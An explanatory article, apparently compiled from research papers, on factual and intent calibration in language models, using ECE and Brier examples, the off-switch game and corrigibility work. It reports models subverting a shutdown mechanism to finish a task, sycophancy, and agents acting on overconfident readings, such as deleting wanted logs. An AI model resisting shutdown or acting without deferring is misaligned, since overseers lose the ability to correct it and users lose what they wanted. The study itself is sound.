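# Factual Calibration and Calibration About User Intent in Language Models

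## Calibration, and the two things a model can be wrong about

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of the text it has received. Its answers can come with a confidence level, given as a percentage, a hedge, or a number that software computes from those probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are right. The idea is much older than language models. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950.

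A model answering a user's question can be unsure about what is true and about what the user wants. Factual calibration concerns the model's confidence that an answer is true when the question has one clear meaning. Intent calibration concerns its confidence about what this user wants from this request. Researchers have measured factual calibration many times, but developers seldom publish it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. It is less clear how far anyone has measured intent calibration.

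### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

In every row the share of right answers falls short of the confidence, so this model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number by averaging the gaps, each weighted by its share of the answers. With $N$ answers sorted into $M$ groups (or "bins") $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

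$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here that is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. Real confidence scores take many values, so whoever computes ECE has to choose the bin boundaries. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates that the same predictions can yield quite different ECE values if the number of bins changes, or if the bins have equal counts instead of equal widths.

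A larger weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to check. Suppose a second model gets the same 72 questions right and gives each of its 100 answers a confidence of 72%. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls this kind of modification "absurd" because replacing a model's confidences with its average accuracy gives a perfect ECE while discarding all their information about individual cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence also has no calibration error.

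The second model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The overconfident model in the table scores 0.62, and the model that gives 72% to everything scores 0.5, so the better calibrated model has poorer discrimination. AUROC cannot detect overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Subtracting ten points from all of them would leave it unchanged.

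The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.2073 and the constant model 0.2016, so the overconfident model does slightly worse, even though its confidences carry some information. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) notes that the score splits into a calibration part and a "refinement" part related to discrimination. The calibration part of the model's score, which comes from the gaps in the last column of the table, is 0.0148. If the model had given 55%, 70% and 80% in place of 60%, 80% and 95%, it would have scored 0.1925 and beaten the constant model.

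The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. Neither exaggeration nor false modesty pays.

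### Three ways to obtain a confidence from a model

All of these measures need a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The verdict comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer, which is whatever a study treats as correct. The confidence can come from several sources.

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text it could output. A token is a word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence in the answer. This is harder in free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that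 can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each string has its own probability, and none of these is the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model states in words or numbers when asked. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prompted models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. The method works on nearly any task and needs no access to the model's internals. But as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, it conflates whether the model has some internal signal of its own uncertainty with whether its words express that signal accurately.

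Sampling-based confidence measures how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times, grouped answers with matching text, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues instead had a second language model reduce each reply to a short canonical answer, so that different ways of saying "Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the most common answer's share of the replies as the confidence.

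These methods can disagree about the same model, and researchers have not agreed on how to rank them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that either token probability or verbalized confidence can look better depending on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence the researchers used.

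Sampling methods treat disagreement between samples as a sign of ignorance, but samples can disagree for other reasons, which will matter for intent. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares a question about the active ingredient in Tylenol with a request to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. In both cases, 18 of 20 sampled replies are correct. For the first, the 18 correct replies all agree, and the estimated confidence is 0.9. For the second, they divide between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the estimate drops to 0.3. A benchmark on which every question has one correct answer could not reveal this effect. As the number of correct answers per question went from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its sampling-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

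### Preference training

Most models that the public uses have gone through preference training, which uses human judgements of which answer is better. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of a large body of text, and usually fine-tune it on example answers first. People then choose between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those choices first train a separate reward model, which assigns a score $r$ to any answer. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, developers fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $e^{r(y_1)} / (e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)})$. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model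 on the pairs themselves. Either way, the data record which answer somebody preferred, but not how often answers of that kind are true or what else the prompt's writer might have meant. The basic training objective also contains no term for calibration. For facts, there is a good deal of evidence that calibration often suffers as a result.

### Readings and answers

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, describe answering a question as two subtasks: determine what the question means, then find the answer to the question so understood. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a possible meaning $d$, they write

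$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

The sum runs over everything the question could mean. They call $d$ a denotation, because the idea comes from systems that translate a question into a formal database query. To answer one of their examples, "Where does the new fallout game take place?", a model must first settle on a game (*Fallout 76*, say) and then produce a place (Appalachia). The model can be uncertain at either step. Intent calibration concerns the first step, $P(d \mid q)$, and factual calibration concerns the second, $P(a \mid d)$.

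People leave out more than which sense of a word they mean, so a broader term than denotation is useful. A reading is one possible interpretation of a request, including wishes the user left unsaid. For example, "Book a table for Friday" has no ambiguous word, but the user may care a great deal whether the restaurant serves vegetarian food. A request is underspecified if it leaves open something the user cares about. The formula also applies to underspecified requests, with $a$ standing for whatever the model does in response.

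Now take the question "What is the population of Georgia?", and suppose that 60% of the people who ask it mean the US state and 40% mean the country. The proportions are invented, but the ambiguity is a familiar one: Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, use "What is the capital of Georgia?" (Atlanta or Tbilisi) as their standard case of a question whose answers conflict. Suppose also that the model has a population figure for each place, gives each figure 95% confidence, and is right about such figures 95% of the time. It replies with the figure for the state. The state has about 11 million inhabitants and the country fewer than 4 million, so that number is of no use to someone who meant the country. The chance that the asker gets what they wanted is

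$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.57.$$

The model's factual confidence is well calibrated, but it gives the asker the right answer 57% of the time. Perfect population figures would raise that to only 60%.

If the reply includes the words "95% confident", the 38-point shortfall has two possible explanations. The percentage may be confidence in the figure alone, assuming the reading is correct. Or it may be meant as the chance of having answered the asker's question, in which case the model's estimate of what askers mean is badly wrong, because it would have to give the state reading a probability of 99% to arrive at about 94%. The percentage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so one has to obtain the model's probabilities over readings separately from its confidence in the answer.

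Scoring only the final product can also hide errors in the two factors, because they can cancel. A model that gave the state 75% and its own population figure 76% would arrive at 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.57, which is exactly right, despite being overconfident about intent and underconfident about the fact. The standard metrics would not detect this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish "aleatoric" uncertainty, which they trace to ambiguity in the input, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and note that calibration metrics treat the two alike.

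The 60/40 split describes askers as a group, and context changes the odds for each one. Someone who has just been discussing flights to Tbilisi probably does not mean the state. Cole and colleagues give the example "Where is the world cup going to be?", which might normally be about the host country, but a fan who lives there may be asking about cities. The distinction between calibration and discrimination therefore applies to intent too. A model that gave the state 60% whoever was asking would be perfectly calibrated over all askers but would not discriminate between them. To be useful, it would have to move towards 95% for some people and 5% for others, and those probabilities would have to match how often such people meant the state.

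It is tempting to think that methods for detecting ambiguity already measure all this. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, analyse one family of such methods. These have a model generate several clarified versions of a question and then compute how much of the uncertainty in its answers is due to the differences between them. In terms of readings, with $H$ for entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), the quantity is

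$$H(\text{answer} \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{d}\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid q, d)\bigr].$$

If every reading leads to one definite answer, and different readings lead to different answers, this quantity is the entropy of the distribution over readings. For a 60/40 split it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two readings. When those conditions fail, the answers can be a misleading measure of ambiguity. A model with information about only one Georgia may give the same figure under both readings, so the calculation misses the ambiguity. Two readings can also share a correct answer. Nahum and colleagues observe that the same building may be the world's tallest whether measured to its highest occupied floor or to its tip. A misreading then does no harm, though it could on the next question. They therefore propose measuring the spread over readings directly, without generating answers.

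That is an improvement in detecting ambiguity, but spread is not calibration. A model that had the Georgia proportions backwards, with 40% for the state and 60% for the country, would have precisely the same entropy of 0.97 bits. It would flag the question as ambiguous, correctly, and would be wrong about which reading was the likelier. To notice the mistake one needs to know what the askers meant, and entropy contains no information about that. (What could supply it is a difficult problem of its own.)

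### What a benchmark of clear questions leaves out

People who build factual benchmarks try to remove doubt about what their questions mean. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, Wei and colleagues required each question to have a "single, indisputable answer". Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped any question where the two answers disagreed. Other benchmarks follow similar rules. The parametric-knowledge test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) admits only questions with one distinct correct answer. *HalluScore* (2026) excludes questions open to several interpretations. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a model to rewrite its questions under a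 rule called "Single-Intent Enforcement".

A grader cannot mark an answer right or wrong while the question is ambiguous, and Wei and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to make factuality measurable. But using only clear questions holds $P(d \mid q)$ near 1 for a single reading, so the sum reduces to $P(a \mid d)$ and the model has no chance to make errors about intent. Suppose the model from the Georgia example gives every answer 95% confidence. On a benchmark of clear questions, it is right 95% of the time and has an ECE of zero. On questions that divide their askers as Georgia does, the same model has an ECE of 0.38. A low ECE on clear questions is therefore evidence only about $P(a \mid d)$.

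How much this matters depends on how often real questions are unclear. Cole and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, a collection drawn from real Google searches, are underspecified. That figure comes from the annotators of AmbigQA, a dataset built on those questions, and is probably somewhat high. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) rechecked AmbigQA and found questions marked ambiguous that have only one answer as worded. One asks when and where the Winter Olympic Games began, and the annotators had simply split it into two questions. Lee and colleagues count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one interpretation. By that test, 206 questions flagged by earlier methods are not ambiguous. For example, the location of the oldest bristlecone pine can be given as a peak, a state or a country, and all three answers are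 true. Even if the share of underspecified questions were much lower, many searches would still have unclear wording. Some ambiguity remains even in SimpleQA, which has an estimated error rate of about 3%. When a third person answered 1,000 of its questions, ambiguous wording was among the most common faults found.

### Agreement and outcomes are different matters

Understanding what a user wants is easy to confuse with agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to shift answers or confidence towards the beliefs a user has expressed, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list it among the ways RLHF can distort confidence. Suppose a user writes, "The state of Georgia has 20 million people, doesn't it?" The question is unambiguous, so a model that replies "yes" has interpreted it correctly but answered it falsely, which is an error in the first factor. A model can also make the reverse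 error, firmly contradicting the user with accurate figures about a place the user didn't mean. Some users may want agreement more than the truth. That wish is then one of the possible readings, and counting how often a model agrees with people does not measure how well calibrated it is about how many users have that wish.

Predicting what an action will do is also a separate skill from judging whether the user wants it done. The distinction matters most for agents, which are systems that run commands, edit files or send messages on a person's behalf. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the project folder", and the agent gives 99% probability to the claim that a certain command will delete 400 old log files. The command runs and the files disappear, so the prediction was good, but the agent could still be wrong about whether the user wanted to keep those logs. Forecasting success doesn't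 solve this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues evaluate "assessors", programs that estimate in advance whether a given model will answer a given benchmark question correctly, and the benchmark already defines what counts as correct. In the folder example, success depends on what the user wanted, which the agent can't learn by predicting the command's effects more accurately.

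## Why overconfidence about intent changes when a system asks or defers

An agent defers when it lets a person approve, correct or stop an action instead of simply taking it. For example, an agent told to clean up a project folder can show the user the command that would delete the old logs and wait. What an agent stands to gain from deferring depends on what it believes about the user's wishes. The standard model of this choice comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which asks when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) emphasises that the same game describes any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human.

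### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an act that has value $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and tries to maximize value for the human. It has three options: act at once, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switch it off, which yields 0.

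A rational human allows the act when $U$ is positive and blocks it when $U$ is negative, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ to the robot. Without the human, the best it can do is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The gain from deferring is never negative. If the robot would otherwise have acted, the human's decision changes the outcome only when $U$ is negative, replacing a loss with zero. If the robot would have done nothing, the decision changes the outcome only when $U$ is positive, replacing zero with a positive payoff. The gain is zero when the robot is certain of the sign of $U$, because it then expects to learn nothing from the human's answer.

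This result requires both uncertainty about $U$ and a human whose answer depends on $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that cannot learn anything more about its objective loses nothing by replacing its distribution over $U$ with the average.

In the game, overconfidence matters surprisingly little if deferring carries no penalty and the human never errs. A robot that is wrongly certain that an act is good expects the human to approve it, so it expects to lose nothing by asking. It also expects to gain nothing, and the game doesn't settle how it breaks the tie. With any doubt about the sign of $U$, it strictly prefers to ask. If it is 99.9% sure that an act is worth +1 and gives the remaining 0.1% to a value of −1, the gain from deferring is 0.001, which is enough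 under these assumptions. Overconfidence does harm by shrinking the gain until a small penalty for asking or a small doubt about the human's reliability outweighs it.

### When deferring has a cost

Questions take up the user's time, and *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should check with their users, starts from the observation that asking about everything defeats the purpose of having an agent. Suppose an act is worth +1 if the agent has read the request correctly and −3 if it has not. If the agent defers, the user blocks every wrong act and allows every right one, but deferring subtracts 0.35 either way. If the agent's reading is right with probability $p$, acting is worth $p - 3(1-p)$ and deferring is worth $p - 0.35$.

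| Probability that the reading is right | Act | Defer | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.20 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0 |

Acting is better than deferring when $p$ is above about 0.883, because the expected harm from a wrong reading, $3(1-p)$, is then less than the penalty of 0.35. When $p$ is below 0.35, even asking a question is not worth its penalty, and the agent should do nothing.

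Now take an agent that gives its reading a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6. It compares 0.60 with 0.55 and acts. On average it gets −0.60, where deferring would have given 0.25. To save what it took to be 0.05, it gave up 0.85. An agent that believed 0.85 would have been overconfident too, but it would have deferred and lost nothing. Miscalibration matters here only when it carries a belief across a threshold, and where the thresholds lie depends on the stakes. (Scoring rules built around the cost of decisions make use of this.)

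The error, as with the log files, is about what the user wants, so correcting it requires changing $P(d \mid q)$, the probability over readings. Perfect knowledge of the act's consequences would not help, because the figures of +1 and −3 are already based on that knowledge. More competence can make things worse. Suppose the command had a 5% chance of doing nothing. The overconfident agent would still act, and its average result would be 0.95 × −0.60 = −0.57. If it learned enough about the file system to choose a command that always works, the average would fall to −0.60, because every unwanted deletion would now succeed.

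Underconfidence also lowers the agent's payoff. An agent that believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.98 defers and gets 0.63 instead of 0.92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied both errors in a version of the game where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The customers' values for an act follow a bell curve, and the robot gets a noisy estimate of what its own customer wants. Combining the two correctly leaves some uncertainty, but the designer can program the robot to have more or less than that. The average value to customers was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective". The result rests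 on convenient assumptions about bell curves, but it directly supports intent calibration, since the quantity that has to match reality is the robot's uncertainty about what this customer wants.

Later work turns the comparison of benefit and burden into rules for when to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which the agent asks only if the information it expects to gain about the user's intent outweighs the burden of the interaction. Such a rule uses the agent's own probabilities, so errors in those probabilities affect when the agent asks.

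### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes approve things they don't want and refuse things they do. Wängberg and colleagues worked out what this does to the game for any distribution over $U$ and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Rearranged, their result is that acting directly beats deferring when

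$$P(\text{good}) \times P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{good}) \times \text{gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad}) \times P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{bad}) \times \text{loss}.$$

The left side is the value that the human's mistaken refusals would lose, and the right side is the harm that their correct refusals would prevent.

If deferring carries no penalty in the earlier example, but the human decides wrongly with the same probability $e$ for good and bad acts, the robot should act when $pe > 3(1-p)(1-e)$. The threshold for $p$ is about 0.964 for a human who errs 10% of the time and about 0.923 for one who errs 20% of the time. At 50%, the human's answers are pure noise and the threshold is 0.75, the point at which acting beats doing nothing. A robot that puts $p$ at 0.95 would therefore ask the human with the 10% error rate but bypass the one with the 20% error rate. If the true value of $p$ is again 0.6,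 bypassing the latter yields −0.60 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 0.24. Overconfidence can thus cause this failure even when asking carries no penalty, if the robot has modest doubts about the user's competence. Exaggerating those doubts has the same effect as being overconfident about the user's intent.

Real people presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this in with a "noisily rational" human, who lets the act go ahead with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, such a person approves an act worth +1 about 73% of the time and an act worth −3 about 5% of the time, which puts the threshold in the example at 0.914. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring becomes

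$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty multiplies the first term, and the second grows with the strength of the robot's opinion. A robot that is sure of itself and facing an erratic human will go its own way. Sometimes that is right: their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car's confidence about where it should go is justified. The trouble is that an agent with unjustified confidence does the same calculation and reaches the same conclusion.

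Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, specify where the robot's beliefs come from. They object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational human as somebody who wants the opposite of what is good for them. This matters little when there are only two options, because any irrationality then amounts to some chance of picking the worse one. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. These choices are noisy because people struggle to tell similar options apart. The robot estimates the human's tastes from them, then decides whether to implement a new recipe, keep the old one or defer.

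Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is imperfect in this way, deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty about the human's tastes. If communication carries a penalty, this holds even when the human is perfectly rational. They assume in both proofs that a robot without uncertainty knows the human's tastes perfectly. For the imperfect human, however, they note that the conclusion depends only on the robot having no uncertainty, so a robot that is certain but mistaken behaves the same way.

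They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random set of tastes and 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the tastes never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximate methods for representing uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they differed little from one another. The simulation confirms the algebra, but the robot with a single estimate is very different from a typical language model, which can spread its probability over several readings. The worked example is closer to a language model's situation because its agent is only 90% sure and still fails to ask.

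Preference training forces people to choose between two answers, which may make them look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and that a robot that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as a mistake. By the inequality above, the robot then has less reason to consult her.

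The user can also lack facts that the agent has. They know whether they want the logs, but may not know which files the command will affect. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an extension of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. An agent that defers therefore needs to tell the user what the action will do, or the user's answer may not reflect what they want.

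### What kind of uncertainty the argument needs

In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, Clark (2026) combines the conditions for deference. The agent must have calibrated uncertainty about its objective and must treat the human's interventions as reasonably rational evidence about that objective. The case for deference weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. Clark argues from the earlier theorems and adds no experiment, and calibration is a stronger condition than those theorems require. In the worked example, any belief between 0.35 and 0.883 leads the agent to defer, but only one of those beliefs is calibrated. Uncertainty leads the agent to defer, but that uncertainty must be calibrated for the agent to defer on the requests that need it and not on the rest.

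Clark also argues that an agent can represent the fact that its goals came from people without that fact influencing how it chooses actions. Similarly, a model might list several readings of a request when asked, but then act as if there were only one. Consistent with this, *DelegationBench* reports that models check with the user less often when they carry out a task than when they judge a proposed action.

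An agent can also be uncertain about intent but leave out the correct reading. Suppose it thinks "clean up the project folder" is equally likely to mean that the user wants to free disk space or wants a tidier listing. Deleting the logs serves both aims, so the agent is certain that $U$ is positive and has no reason to ask. If the user needs the logs for an audit and the agent gave that reading no probability, its uncertainty between the other two won't stop it from deleting them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes the general point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's objective by observing and interacting with them. If programmers make an error in how the robot represents the possible objectives (the paper analyses a reversed sign), the robot can ignore instructions to shut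 down even though it was designed to be uncertain about the objective.

### Deference without uncertainty

The main objection to this argument is that deference need not depend on the agent's doubts about what people want, because developers can train or instruct a system to defer. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several ways to do this, including human feedback that specifically rewards deference and adversarial tests designed to provoke the opposite. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts correction. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, so it gains nothing extra by actually blocking a change. Hudson tested the method in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, on language models.

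Another approach gives deference absolute priority. If obeying a stop instruction earned a bonus of 100, a task worth 101 would outweigh it. A lexical ordering compares options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no task is valuable enough to justify disobeying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds such an ordering into the agent's utilities and proves that it secures deference in a version of the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues defend uncertainty in their account of how a robot should assist people, but they also use lexical priority for shutdown. Anthropic gives a related rationale in its constitution for its Claude models, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The company explains that safety takes priority because its efforts to give Claude good values may fail. The developer's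 doubt justifies the rule, which is meant to hold however confident the model is in itself.

The objection is right that a system can accept correction without being uncertain. Whether training or instruction achieves this in practice is a separate question. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including Grok 4 and GPT-5 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

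Even a perfectly obedient agent has to decide when to consult someone. In the off-switch game, the robot announces what it is about to do and accepts the answer in a single move. A rule about obeying stop instructions covers only accepting the answer. The user who wanted the logs will not say "stop" if they don't know a deletion is coming, and the files may be gone by the time they notice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the related point that an uncertainty estimate is useful only if it triggers while recovery is still possible.

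Developers could require the agent to ask before every deletion, so that it never has to estimate intent. But the agent may then check in more often than people want, a drawback that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also attributes to training for corrigibility. In the worked example, if the agent reads 98% of requests correctly, asking every time yields 0.63 per request, while acting yields 0.92. Exempting the clear requests would recover most of the difference, but then the agent has to judge which requests are clear. If it is 90% sure when it should be 60% sure, it will exempt some requests where asking would have been better than acting.

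## Measurements on factual questions, before and after preference training

Researchers have often found that language models are overconfident on factual questions, for example 90% sure when they should be 60% sure. Several have compared models before and after training to find where the overconfidence comes from. Their results depend on which stages of training they compare and on whether they measure confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples or the model's own statements.

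### Early results, 2022 and 2023

The claim that preference training harms calibration goes back to two reports on models that developers replaced long ago. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the token probability of each answer letter with how often that option was right. Their largest base models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options in a familiar format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

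For free-text answers, the researchers instead sampled an answer, asked the model whether that proposed answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to the token "true". This measure, P(True), is still in use. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before answering it, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

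Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated because they were too extreme. A single adjustment removed most of the error. It divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a "temperature", here 2.5, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to 1. With two options, this changes 99% to 86% and leaves 50% unchanged. The adjustment never changes which option is more likely, so its success suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

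OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plots of the effect. They compare the token probabilities of GPT-4's answer letters with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. OpenAI did not separate the stages of post-training, which include fine-tuning on example answers as well as RLHF, so the plots don't show whether preference training caused the increase. They also don't cover verbalized confidence, which is what a user of a chat service would see.

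### Stated confidence before and after PPO and DPO

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training on example answers, with versions that then had preference training. The GPT-4 plots lack this comparison. The preference training was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, for the pair built on Llama 3 8B, and DPO for the pair built on Tulu 2 7B. All four models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of ratings. After PPO or DPO, the ratings clustered at the top of the scale.

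To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models. They appended a confidence rating, such as "Confidence: 2", to answers from RewardBench, a dataset that gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Low ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high ratings from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it had a high rating than when it had a low one, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the ratings.

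This test included a DPO model, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO and $\pi$ the model after it, the implicit reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Rearranging gives a simple account of why preference training can make token probabilities more extreme. The odds between two answers get multiplied by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives two answers 70% and 30%, the rewards differ by 1 in favour of the likelier answer, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds rise from 2.3 to about 17, and the 70% becomes 95%. Nothing in the formula makes 95% match how often that answer is true.

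The reward-model test is somewhat artificial. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data seldom contains numerical confidence ratings, so the models were scoring text unlike most of what they were trained on. They may have been generalizing from a human dislike of hedging, but the test doesn't show that directly. It also doesn't show how much the bias affects ordinary RLHF, in which answers rarely end with a rating.

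### What happened to calibration error

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves and tested them on six datasets, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The results were mixed, although the researchers summarize them as worse calibration after PPO. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell after PPO in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and prompt. For Mistral 7B, it rose on five of the six datasets when the model answered directly, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points.

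Here are the Llama results for CommonsenseQA, without written reasoning. The last three rows are variants of PPO.

| Training after SFT | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

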